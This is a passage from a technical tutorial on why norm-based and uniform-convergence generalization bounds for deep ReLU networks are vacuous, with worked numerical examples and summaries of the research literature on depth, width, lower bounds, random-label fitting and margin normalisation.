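The factor of 2 comes from the asymmetry of ReLU. With an odd activation, negating a neuron's weights negates its output, so the absolute value adds no extra factor. Neyshabur and colleagues use this to avoid the exponential factor for odd activations when the weights into each neuron have bounded absolute sum. With ReLU, a layer can raise the complexity even if its norm is 1, as they show with three inputs. Suppose the lower layers can produce the outputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) on these inputs, and any mixture of the two. The largest |Σσᵢg(xᵢ)| is 2 for six of the eight sign patterns and 0 for the other two, where the first two signs agree and the third differs.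 A new neuron that takes half the difference of the two outputs, (½, −½, 0), and applies ReLU has output (½, 0, 0). This gives ½ on those two patterns, which raises the average from 1.5 to 1.625.

So no layer-by-layer proof can show that a layer of norm 1 always leaves the complexity unchanged. But in this example the complexity rises by only a twelfth, far less than doubling, and the example does not rule out a better bound on the whole network.

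### Moving the factor into a logarithm

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, found such a bound by peeling a different quantity. The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so for any λ > 0

n · Rad(F) ≤ (1/λ) · ln E sup exp( λ Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) )

The peeling step works inside the exponential too, and each layer again costs a factor of 2. These factors now multiply together inside the logarithm, so d layers contribute d·ln 2/λ instead of 2^d. Here d counts the head as a layer. Once all the layers are gone, the only random quantity left is the length of Σσᵢxᵢ times the product of the norms, which we call M from here on. Taking the exponential of this length adds a term for its fluctuations, at most λM²n/2. A large λ shrinks the depth term and a small λ shrinks the fluctuation term. The best compromise gives

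Rad(F) ≤ ( √(2 ln 2 · d) + 1 ) · M / √n

For the ten layers of the running example, the factor in brackets is 4.7, compared with 512 in the earlier bound. At 50 layers it is 9.3, compared with 2⁴⁹.

The complexity is now 4.7 × 1,414, or about 6,700. The margin bound doubles it, so the bound on the error rate is the margin error plus about 13,400, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the complexity to 1 would take about 2×10¹² examples, and reducing the doubled term to 1 would take four times as many.

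Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, give the general rule that the number of examples needed grows like r^L when every layer has unit spectral norm and r equal singular values. With r = 10 and L = 9, r^L is a billion. The head's squared norm multiplies this by 100, and the depth factor multiplies it by another 22.

With no restriction on the encoder, the complexity was 10, so the norm bound is almost 700 times worse than this trivial limit. Most of the excess comes from the hypothesis class, not from slack in the proof. A Frobenius-norm limit of √10 allows a matrix with one nonzero singular value, equal to √10, and nine such layers can stretch an input by a factor of 31,600. Golowich and colleagues prove that a class with only Frobenius limits can have complexity of order M/√n. In the example, when all the inputs are the same unit vector,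 the complexity is about 0.8 × 1,414 ≈ 1,100, within a factor of six of the upper bound.

Golowich and colleagues also remove the dependence on depth entirely, under stronger assumptions. If the product of the Frobenius norms is bounded and the product of the spectral norms is not too small, some early layer must be close to a rank-one matrix, which passes on only a single number. The layers above it then compute a function of one variable, however many there are, and such functions are easy to cover. The resulting bound doesn't depend on depth or width, but it shrinks like 1/n^(1/4) instead of 1/√n. At 50,000 examples, this divides the bound by 15 instead of 224. The product of the norms must also stay bounded as layers are added, which Golowich and colleagues call quite restrictive in practice, since a Frobenius norm of 2 in each of d layers makes the product 2^d.

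Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, applies the same argument to successive blocks of layers and usually removes the √d without giving up the 1/√n rate. The bound is

Rad(F) ≤ 15 · M/√n · √( R₀ + R₁ + ⋯ + R_{d−1} )

where Rⱼ is the product of the spectral norms of the first j layers divided by the product of their Frobenius norms, and R₀ = 1. In the running example each layer divides this ratio by √10, so the sum stays below 1.47 at any depth. The constant of 15 cancels the advantage for shallow networks, though. The factor in front of M/√n is 18, compared with 4.7 for Golowich and colleagues, and it becomes the smaller of the two only beyond about 210 layers. A more flexible version in the same paper brings 18 down to about 7.4, which pays off from about 30 layers. In every version the product of the Frobenius norms remains.

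### Covering the layers

Peeling gives a product of Frobenius norms because it measures each layer by a norm that counts all its directions. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) uses covering numbers to get a product of spectral norms instead, which is only 10 in the running example. The covering number of a class at scale ε is the size of the smallest set of predictors such that every predictor in the class is within ε of one in the set, measured by their outputs on the sample.

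They build the list one layer at a time. Take a layer with weight matrix W, and let X be the matrix of its inputs, one column per example. We need a list of matrices, one of which gives nearly the same product as WX. Up to a rescaling, W is a weighted average of very simple matrices, each with a single nonzero entry. Draw k of these at random, with the weights as probabilities, and average them. The average squared error of the resulting product is at most (b‖X‖)²/k, where ‖X‖ is the Frobenius norm of X and b is the (2,1)-norm of the layer, the sum of the lengths of the rows of W. Some choice of k simple matrices must do at least as well as this average. There are 2H² simple matrices, one for each position and sign, so at most (2H²)^k choices exist, and the list for one layer satisfies

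ln(length of list) ≤ k · ln(2H²), with k about (b‖X‖/ε)²

Now stack the layers. Replacing a matrix with its nearest neighbour on the list shifts the output of that layer by at most ε. The next layer multiplies this shift by at most its spectral norm, and ReLU never increases it. An error made in one layer therefore reaches the score multiplied by at most the spectral norms of all the layers above. The list for the whole network has at most as many entries as the product of the lengths of the layers' lists, so the logarithms add up. After choosing how much error to allow in each layer and combining the lists at all scales (a standard step known as Dudley's entropy integral), Bartlett and colleagues obtain

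error rate ≤ margin error + (C / γ√n) · (s₁s₂⋯s_d) · ( Σⱼ (bⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3) )^(3/2) + smaller terms

for inputs of norm at most 1. Here sⱼ is the spectral norm of layer j, bⱼ is its (2,1)-norm, and C = 72·ln(2H)·ln n, which is about 5,400 in the running example. We can call the sum raised to the power 3/2 the correction.

The (2,1)-norm depends on how a layer spreads its weights over the neurons. For a matrix with ten singular values of 1, the norm is 10 if only ten neurons have nonzero weights, and 71.6 if all 512 neurons have incoming weight vectors of the same length. With evenly spread weights, the correction is 1,950. Multiplying this by the spectral product of 10 and dividing by √n gives 87, and multiplying by the constant C gives about 470,000.

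| Bound | Factors multiplied by 1/√n | Added to the margin error |
|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | 2⁹ × Frobenius product | 1,450,000 |
| Bartlett and colleagues | 5,400 × spectral product × 1,950 | 470,000 |
| Sellke | 18 × Frobenius product | 51,000 |
| Golowich and colleagues | 4.7 × Frobenius product | 13,400 |
| Scores limited to ±10, encoder ignored | none | 20 |

The covering bound is larger than that of Golowich and colleagues here because of its constants. It grows much more slowly with depth, and if we add layers of the same kind, it is the smaller bound from thirteen encoder layers on. More careful bookkeeping would make the constant several times smaller, but even with C set to 1 the term is 87, which is worse than ignoring the encoder.

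The quantity bⱼ can measure the distance of a weight matrix from a reference matrix chosen before seeing the data, such as the random starting weights, or the identity for a residual network, whose layers add their output to their input. This shrinks the correction when training has moved the weights only a little, but doesn't change the product of spectral norms. The practitioner can also measure the norms on the trained network, because Bartlett and colleagues split δ over the possible values of every norm, much as for the ratio B/γ with a frozen encoder. With two norms for each of ten layers, the split raises the confidence term in the example from under 2 points to about 14.

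### Depth

All of these bounds contain a product with one factor per layer, so they grow or shrink exponentially with depth unless the factors are close to 1. With a spectral norm of 1.5 in every layer, the product is 58 at 10 layers and 6×10⁸ at 50. The bounds multiply this product by the head's norm, which is 10 here, and divide by √n, so the number of examples needed grows with the square of the product. The 50-layer encoder would need about 4×10¹⁹ examples to bring this quantity down to 1.

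Rescaling the weights doesn't tighten the bound. Multiplying one layer by c and dividing another by c leaves a ReLU network's scores and the product of its norms unchanged. Dividing every layer by 1.5 brings the product down to 1, but it shrinks the margins by the same factor as the product. As with the head alone, only the ratio of the product to the margin matters, which is why later work on norm bounds uses margins divided by norms.

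Even if training could hold every spectral norm at exactly 1 without losing any margin, the covering bound would still grow with depth through its correction. The (2,1)-norm of a matrix is never smaller than its spectral norm, so each term of the sum is at least 1 and the correction is at least d^(3/2). Golowich and colleagues point out that this makes the bound trivial once the depth reaches about the cube root of the sample size, even if the product of the norms is constant. With 50,000 examples, C set to 1 and every term of the sum at its minimum of 1, the bound becomes trivial at about 37 layers if the product of the norms is 1, and at 8 layers with the running example's head of norm 10.

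More recent work reduces the explicit dependence on depth by restricting the class differently. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) defines its classes by a norm on the functions a network computes and gets an explicit factor of about √L, or L in the less favourable case, up to logarithms. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) studies networks whose weights end up close to their starting values after training. Earlier analyses of this setting usually had a factor exponential in depth because they controlled the Lipschitz constants of all networks near the start. The paper's Rademacher bound has no explicit dependence on L. Both papers' bounds can still grow with depth through their other factors.

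### Width

None of the bounds above contains the width directly, except inside a logarithm. It comes back through the norms, because a dense matrix acts in many directions. Take an H×H matrix with independent random entries, scaled so that its spectral norm is 1. Its singular values spread out between 0 and 1, and its Frobenius norm is about √H/2. Its rows all have about the same length, and they add up to a (2,1)-norm of about H/2. With nine such layers and the same head, the numbers are:

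| Width | Frobenius norm per layer | Frobenius product of the encoder | Correction in the covering bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 11.3 | 3×10⁹ | 6,900 |
| 2,048 | 22.6 | 1.6×10¹² | 28,000 |

Making the layers four times wider doubles each Frobenius norm, which multiplies the peeling bounds by 2⁹ = 512. The covering bound grows only fourfold, because the (2,1)-norms add across layers instead of multiplying. Nagarajan shows this dependence by rewriting the covering bound with depth times the square root of width as a separate factor. This factor is 226 in the running example, and the rest of the correction is 8.6.

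Trained matrices usually have a few large singular values and many small ones, so their Frobenius norms are lower than those of random matrices with the same spectral norm. The running example, with ten equal singular values out of 512, already favours the bound.

Whether the bound grows with width depends on which norm we limit. Neyshabur and colleagues consider norms that measure the weights into each neuron and then combine these measurements across the layer. Limiting a layer's Frobenius norm keeps the width out of the bound, but limiting the length of each neuron's incoming weights separately does not, and they show that no proof can remove this dependence in networks of three or more layers. Suppose we make H copies of a neuron and let the next layer average them, with weight 1/H on each copy. The function is the same and each copy's incoming weights have the same length as the original's,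 but the averaging neuron's incoming weights have length only 1/√H. Repeating this with enough neurons makes the product of these lengths as small as we like, so a class with a tiny limit on that product can still fit any labels.

### Worst-case stretching and real inputs

The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. *On the Generalization of Neural Networks* (Tsilivis and Zou, 2023) derives this bound one layer at a time. Each weight matrix multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most its spectral norm, and ReLU never increases that distance. The bound is exact only if the difference between the two inputs points in the direction the first layer stretches most, the resulting difference points in the direction the second layer stretches most, and so on to the top, without ReLU switching off any neuron that carries the difference.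 There is no reason to expect differences between real inputs to line up this way with every layer.

In a freshly initialised network, the product of spectral norms can be far larger than the stretch that typical inputs undergo. ReLU networks are commonly initialised by drawing each layer's weights at random with variance 2/H. Each layer then has a spectral norm of about 2.8, and the product over nine layers is about 11,600. But multiplying by the weights doubles an input's squared length on average, and ReLU then halves it, so typical inputs leave the ninth layer at about their original length. The average squared distance between two inputs doesn't grow either. The bound therefore includes a stretch factor of 11,600 that doesn't occur for inputs chosen independently of the weights.

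The covering proof uses the worst case in two places. It bounds the lengths of the inputs to each layer by multiplying the spectral norms of the layers below, and it bounds how far an error in one layer can grow on its way to the score by multiplying the spectral norms of the layers above. We can measure both quantities on the training data for the trained network, but inserting the measured values would be invalid, just as it was for the length of the random walk.

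One solution is to build the measurements into the loss, so that an example also counts as an error if its activations, or the network's sensitivity around it, exceed a set limit. Ledent and colleagues report that this technique, called loss function augmentation, greatly weakens the exponential dependence on depth. They judge that bounds using only weight norms are mostly vacuous, by large margins. Bartlett and colleagues had left open the related question of whether averages over the data could replace the worst-case Lipschitz constants of the activation functions.

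### Lower bounds

A lower bound on the complexity of a class shows how much of an upper bound is unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues prove one for ReLU networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most r, using the fact that a deep network can compute a linear predictor. The first layer computes ReLU(a·x) and ReLU(−a·x) in two neurons, the middle layers pass the two numbers on unchanged, and the last layer subtracts them, which gives a·x. The first and last layers each multiply the product of spectral norms by an extra √2, so the class contains every linear predictor of norm up to r/2. Its complexity is therefore at least a constant times r/√n for inputs of norm 1. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) extends this construction to general activations, with which the network computes the linear predictor up to a small error.

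In the running example r is 10, and this argument shows that the class must add at least 3 points to the margin error. This lower bound is too far below the upper bound of 470,000 to explain why the upper bound is vacuous. For the 50-layer encoder with spectral norms of 1.5, however, the argument is enough. The complexity of that class is at least about 10 million, so any proof that limits only the spectral norms and bounds the complexity of the scores gives a vacuous guarantee.

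The lower bound of Golowich and colleagues concerns width. Suppose the inputs are H perpendicular unit vectors, each repeated n/H times. Let the first layer multiply coordinate k by a weight wₖ between −1 and 1, which keeps the spectral norm at 1 however many coordinates there are. Let the activation output the largest coordinate. The score of an input in direction k is then proportional to wₖ if wₖ is positive and 0 otherwise. For given random signs, the network can set wₖ to 1 wherever the signs in group k add up to a positive number, and to −1 elsewhere. Each group adds about 0.4·√(n/H) to the sum on average, and there are H groups, so the complexity is about

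0.4 · (product of spectral norms) · √(H/n)

The factor √H shows that limits on spectral norms alone can't give a bound that is independent of width. With 512 neurons and spectral norms whose product is 10, the complexity is 0.4 and the margin bound adds 81 percentage points, which makes it vacuous for two balanced classes. The covering bound is consistent with this result because its (2,1)-norms grow with the number of directions in use. The construction needs an activation that takes a maximum over neurons, as the pooling layers of image networks do, so it doesn't settle whether the result holds for networks that use only ReLU.

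Golowich and colleagues note that covering all functions with a given Lipschitz constant gives a bound that uses only spectral norms and leaves out the width of the hidden layers. This bound shrinks like 1/n^(1/D), where n is the sample size and D is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images D is 3,072, so doubling the sample would lower the bound by about 0.02%.

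## Finding out why a computed bound is vacuous

A computed bound can exceed 100% because the proof is loose, because the class is rich enough to match any labels, or because uniform convergence is the wrong tool for the trained model. The bound's value doesn't show which of these applies, and each has a different remedy, so it helps to identify the cause first, starting with the easiest check.

### A loose inequality

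In the running example, the Frobenius norms allow scores up to 316,000, but the trained network's scores stay between −10 and 10. Replacing 316,000 with 10 in the bound of Golowich and colleagues reduces the added term from 13,400 to 0.42, or 42 percentage points. The result isn't a certificate, because the 10 describes only the trained network, but it shows that the gap between allowed and actual scores accounts for nearly all of the excess. For a network without such a limit on its scores, a similar check compares the product of spectral norms with the largest ratio of score difference to input distance over pairs of training inputs.

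A large mismatch proves that the inequality is loose, but the class may be too rich for a better inequality to help. We can check this by retraining the network with a coin-flip label on every training input. If it gets a fraction a of these labels right, its average agreement with the random signs is 2a − 1. The complexity of the classifiers is at least about that large, because it depends on the best predictor in the class and training may have found a worse one. For outputs of ±1, the bound adds exactly this complexity to the training error. So 55% accuracy on random labels means that the bound adds at least about 10 points, and 75% means at least about 50, which makes the bound vacuous for two balanced classes. One set of random labels is enough with 50,000 examples, because by McDiarmid's inequality the best agreement on a single draw exceeds its average by more than 1.1 points at most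 5% of the time.

A network that fits random labels shows that the class has high Rademacher complexity only if the network belongs to the class that the bound covers. Suppose the bound covers networks with a norm product of at most 10 at margin 1, and fitting random labels at that margin takes a product of 10,000. The network that fits them is outside the class, so it isn't evidence that the class is too complex. If no network within the limits gets far above 50% accuracy on random labels, the inequality used to bound the complexity is probably too loose. This isn't conclusive, because training can fail to find a fit that exists.

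### A class that can fit anything

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. These are their results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or randomly cropped copies of the images:

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
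|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.4 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1.7 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1.2 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. They fitted the random labels with the same learning-rate schedule, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They also fitted images of random noise. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels across 1,000 classes, and about 90% with the usual regularisers.

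The Inception network has a generalisation gap of 14 points on the true labels and 90 on the random ones. The architecture, inputs and sample size are the same in both cases, and so is the Rademacher complexity of the scores, which does not depend on the labels. Any bound that uses only these quantities must allow for a gap of 90 points on the random labels, and therefore on the true labels too. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues in the other direction. If the class were simple, the gap would be small for any labels, so a network with chance-level risk on random labels would have a high training error. Its training error is close to zero, so the class is not simple.

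Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d. They project the inputs onto a direction that gives each one a different value, and sort them by that value. The network has one neuron per input, with a threshold just below that input's value, so each neuron responds only to its own input and those above it. They can then set the output weights one at a time from the lowest input up, each correcting one input's score without changing the scores of those below it. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images this takes about 103,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

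Restricting the class can change the result of the random-label experiment. With weight decay, AlexNet no longer converged on the random labels, although Inception and the three-layer network still fitted them perfectly. Zhang and colleagues allow that further limits on the networks might give a useful bound, but they say the norm limits of Neyshabur and colleagues don't seem to explain the observed behaviour. The random-label experiment concerns everything an architecture can do, but the networks that training reaches from real labels could be a far smaller set.

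### When only the predictors that training reaches count

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) restrict the class to the predictors that the algorithm produces from typical samples of the actual distribution, where the typical samples make up at least 1 − δ of the probability. No uniform bound can use a smaller class and still cover the trained model. They then construct a problem in which every predictor in this class has a tiny error, but the uniform bound is still nearly 100%.

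Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise is Gaussian with variance 32/D per coordinate, so its squared length is about 32, and it has nothing to do with the label. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 per example, which gives it the signal weights 2nu and noise weights equal to the sum of yᵢ times the noise of example i. With 50,000 examples and D = 50 million, we can work out its score times the label on three kinds of input:

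| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | 36 |
| Fresh example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | −28 |

The classifier has memorised the noise in its training examples, but it still misclassifies only about 0.004% of fresh inputs. If we reverse the noise in every training example, however, it gets all of them wrong.

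This reversed set is as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform bound at 95% confidence may fail on 5% of samples, so for at least 90% of samples it holds on both the sample and its reversed version. Training on one of these samples gives a predictor in the class with a true risk of 0.004% and an empirical risk of 100% on the reversed sample. Since the bound holds there, it must be at least 99.996%. The reversed samples can't all fall in the excluded 5%, because each predictor has a different one and the excluded 5% must be the same for all predictors.

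In this argument, the reversed sample overstates the predictor's risk, which is a harmless error. The theorem therefore covers only two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between risk and empirical risk in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques do bound both directions, and that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern the average error of randomised predictors, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

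The Rademacher bound limits only how far test error can exceed training error, but it fails here too. If we reverse the noise in any subset of the training examples and train on the result, the new predictor is wrong on exactly that subset of the original sample. Training can therefore produce almost any pattern of right and wrong answers, and the bound adds nearly 100 percentage points to the training error. The simpler norm bound for linear predictors is worse. The weights have norm 6√n, the inputs have norm √32 and the training margin is about 36, so this bound adds about 190 points at every sample size.

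Nagarajan and Kolter repeat the test on a trained network. They draw inputs uniformly from two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and train a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell the spheres apart. The test error falls roughly as 1/√n between 4,000 and 65,000 examples. They then move each training point to the other sphere and switch its label, which gives a sample from the same distribution. The network misclassifies every moved point. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale, with small fluctuations around the training points that make uniform bounds vacuous. Their results leave open whether uniform convergence works with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

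This test is hard to run on photographs because nobody knows an exact transformation that turns one sample into another equally likely one. One can instead compute the bound at several sample sizes. In five-layer networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with one example per gradient step, Nagarajan and Kolter found that the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and that the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and similar ones grew at least as fast as n^0.68. The test error fell as 1/n^0.43. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error by a factor of 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds scaled better with larger batches. A bound that grows with n suggests that more data won't make it useful, though the growth doesn't prove that every uniform bound would fail.

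This is consistent with the classical theorem that a class of classifiers is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain why one algorithm generalises on one distribution.

### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a nearby predictor instead of the trained one. For a trained predictor h and a surrogate Q, the gap splits exactly:

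R(h) − R̂(h) = [R(h) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [R̂(Q) − R̂(h)]

The brackets contain the difference in risk between h and Q, the surrogate's generalisation gap, and the surrogate's extra training error. Uniform convergence is needed only to control the second.

Their example works the same way as Nagarajan and Kolter's. Inputs are strings of, say, 100 random bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of them are ones. The learned classifier is wrong only on the exact opposites of its training inputs, so its risk is negligible, but it misclassifies all of a sample made of those opposites. The surrogate replaces the first k bits of every training input with new random bits. This leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the surrogate's average risk equals the classifier's, but its error on the opposites falls to about 2^(−k). With 50,000 examples, their bound on the average gap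 is about 71 percentage points when k = 20 and less than 0.1 when k = 30.

The analysis also covers linear regression, where the surrogate is the predictor that training would have produced from noise-free labels. Practitioners can't build either surrogate, because one requires the input distribution and the other requires the noise-free labels. The decomposition is still useful for certification whenever we can construct Q and measure how much it differs from h.

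Another reply restricts uniform convergence to predictors that fit the training data perfectly (interpolators). This excludes the predictor trained on the reversed sample in the linear construction, because it gets the original sample wrong. Lookup tables also fit perfectly, so the class needs a norm limit as well. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) studies linear regression with a few useful inputs and a huge number of nearly useless ones. As the sample grows, the risk of the smallest-norm interpolator approaches the lowest possible value, the noise variance σ². But over all predictors with norms no larger than this interpolator's, the worst gap between risk and training error grows without limit, and any two-sided bound on the predictors that training reaches is at least 3σ². Over interpolators whose norm is at most α times the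 smallest, the worst risk is exactly α²σ² in the limit, so an interpolator with a norm 10% above the minimum has a risk of at most 1.21σ².

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extends this to general Gaussian inputs. Interpolating linear predictors of norm at most B have risk at most about B² times the average squared length of an input, divided by n. The multiplier tends to 1, but with the largest constant the theorem allows, it is still about 1.5 at 50,000 examples and 95% confidence. The result also needs Gaussian inputs and squared loss, so it can't certify the running example. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) proves that bounds of a commonly used type must sometimes be very loose for interpolating linear predictors. Koehler and colleagues point out that these bounds can't use the fact that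 the training error is zero.

It is still unclear whether uniform convergence can explain why practical networks generalise, according to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), which lists evidence on both sides.

### Bounds that ignore the algorithm or the data

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 networks. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, asked why none of the proposed bounds was tight in every setting, and whether any bound could be. Their negative results apply to overparameterised settings, where the sample is too small for any algorithm to learn every distribution under consideration.

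Suppose a class has VC dimension d, meaning that d is the size of the largest set of inputs it can label in every possible way. Choose one labelling of such a set at random as the truth, and draw n ≤ d/2 examples uniformly from the set. The sample reveals at most half of the labels, and the others remain random. Suppose training returns a predictor h that fits the sample. If the algorithm always returns h, whatever the data, and h happens to be the truth, its risk is 0. If the algorithm instead picked h at random from the predictors that fit the sample, h is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, so its risk is at least about 25%. A bound computed only from h, the sample and the class has the same value in both cases, so in one of them it differs from the true risk by at least about 12.5 points.

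Gastpar and colleagues prove that every such bound misses by about this much either on the fixed algorithms, which are trivially simple, or on roughly half of all pairs of a distribution and an algorithm that fits the training data perfectly. For 50,000 examples, the theorem requires a VC dimension of at least 100,000. Zhang and colleagues' construction gives a two-layer network with about 203,000 weights that reaches this dimension on inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images. Gastpar and colleagues include Rademacher, spectral-norm and Frobenius-norm bounds among the affected bounds, but acknowledge that other researchers may classify some of them differently.

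A bound that takes the learning algorithm into account can still fail to estimate the risk accurately. Parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd, are an example. An algorithm that favours some parities does well when the true function is one of them. But a small sample from another parity may also fit a favoured one, which is then wrong on half of all inputs, and the sample isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. When an algorithm with such a bias has fewer examples than input bits, no estimate of its risk is within 25 percentage points of the true value with more than 86% probability for every parity. This result applies to at least some neural networks, since some can learn parities by gradient descent.

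These are limits on tightness across many situations. They don't invalidate any bound or show that a given bound is loose for a given network on real images, whose labels aren't random. Gastpar and colleagues see two ways to get a tight bound. One is to state the distributions it is meant for, and the other is to assume something about the algorithm that rules out biases like the one towards parities.

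Stability is one such assumption. *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum et al., 2025) proves that a tight bound exists if removing a block of examples barely changes the loss. It also strengthens the impossibility result for classes of VC dimension d when the sample is smaller than √d/10. With 50,000 examples, that result applies only if the VC dimension exceeds 250 billion. The problem is largely open for sample sizes between √d and d.

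Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, show that leave-one-out estimates, which train on all examples but one and test on that one, are accurate whenever removing a single example barely matters. In general this requires training n times, but they avoid the repetition for a classifier that combines a simple base rule with a memorised list of exceptions. This classifier's training error is always zero, so it is useless as an estimate of risk. They instead use the fraction of examples that occur only once in the sample and that the base rule gets wrong. This works if the base rule comes from a class whose VC dimension is small compared with n, however long the list of exceptions.

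### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The norm product is far above the measured stretch, and no network within the norm limits fits random labels | Keep uniform convergence, but use finer norms and margins, or build limits on the measured stretch into the loss |
| Networks within the limits fit random labels | Use PAC-Bayes or compression bounds, which depend on the particular solution that training found, or freeze the encoder |
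| A reversed sample defeats the network, or the bound grows with the sample size | Certify a nearby randomised or simplified predictor, and measure how often it disagrees with the trained one |

If the class can fit random labels, better constants or a finer layer-by-layer analysis can't make the bound non-vacuous unless they also shrink the class. For a network with small fluctuations around its training points, a PAC-Bayes certificate covers only the randomised predictor, and extending it to the original network takes a separate argument. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, no uniform bound for the classifier without its noise weights extends to the original classifier.

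Two newer approaches keep some uniformity but use more information about the distribution or the algorithm. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) controls the Rademacher complexity through the classifier's stability on the actual distribution, so the small fluctuations matter less. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) combines the algorithm's stability with the complexity of a data-dependent set of predictors. Its estimated bounds are typically about ten times the worst gap observed in that set.

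Fresh labelled data can be used to bound a classifier's error, regardless of why the computed bound is vacuous. This works even for the classifier in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, because a held-out test set is independent of the noise that the classifier memorised.

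## Tightening norm-based bounds with margins and finer norms

Norm-based bounds divide some measure of the weights by the margin γ and by √n. With the sample size n fixed, a practitioner can shrink such a bound by finding larger margins relative to the norms, or by using a measure of the weights that is smaller for the same network. In the running example, the complexity term has to fall from at least 13,400 to below 0.5.

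### Margins relative to the norms

Raw margins are a poor guide to generalisation, because rescaling the weights changes them without changing any prediction. Bartlett and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with true labels and one with random labels, and found similar margins in both, although the second network had learned nothing useful for new images.

They therefore divide each margin by the quantity that appears in their covering bound:

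normalised margin = margin / ( R_spec · ‖X‖ / n )

Here R_spec, the spectral complexity, is the product of the layers' spectral norms multiplied by the correction for their (2,1)-norms, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the inputs' squared norms. For inputs of norm 1, ‖X‖/n is 1/√n. In the running example, R_spec is 10 × 1,950 = 19,500, so the divisor R_spec‖X‖/n is 87, and a raw margin of 1 becomes a normalised margin of 0.011.

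Ignoring constants and logarithms, the complexity term is 1 divided by the normalised margin. Getting it below 50 percentage points requires normalised margins above 2, or raw margins above 174. The scores lie between −10 and 10, so no raw margin can exceed 10, and no choice of γ makes the covering bound useful for this network.

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image network, with plain stochastic gradient descent and no weight decay or normalisation layers. On CIFAR-10, the normalised margins were clearly smaller for the network trained on random labels than for the one trained on true labels. Margins were far larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but with random labels MNIST became as hard as CIFAR-10, or slightly harder. Replacing the CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance gave even smaller margins. The weights kept growing throughout training,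 but the distribution of normalised margins stabilised. Adding weight decay did not visibly improve that distribution.

They used the bound to draw these distributions and did not convert it into an error rate, so there is no number to compare with random guessing. But one of their comparisons implies a limit. The normalised margins for CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of pictures in 100 classes, look about the same as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels, so the bound has about the same value for both. A valid error bound for random labels on ten classes must be at least 90%, so the bound for CIFAR-100 must also be at least about 90%, whatever the network has learned.

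Where the complexity term is small enough, the choice of γ matters. A larger γ shrinks the complexity term but counts more training examples as margin errors. Take the frozen encoder of the running example, whose complexity term is 8.9 points divided by γ, and suppose the head leaves 1% of the training examples with margins below 0.5, 5% below 1 and 20% below 2:

| γ | Margin error | Complexity term | Sum |
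|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 4.5 | 24.5 |

The best γ is the value at which a small increase adds as much to the margin error as it removes from the complexity term. Practitioners can search for it on the training sample because Bartlett and colleagues' theorem holds for all γ simultaneously. For a frozen encoder, the search again requires splitting δ over the candidate values of γ.

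### Distance from the starting weights

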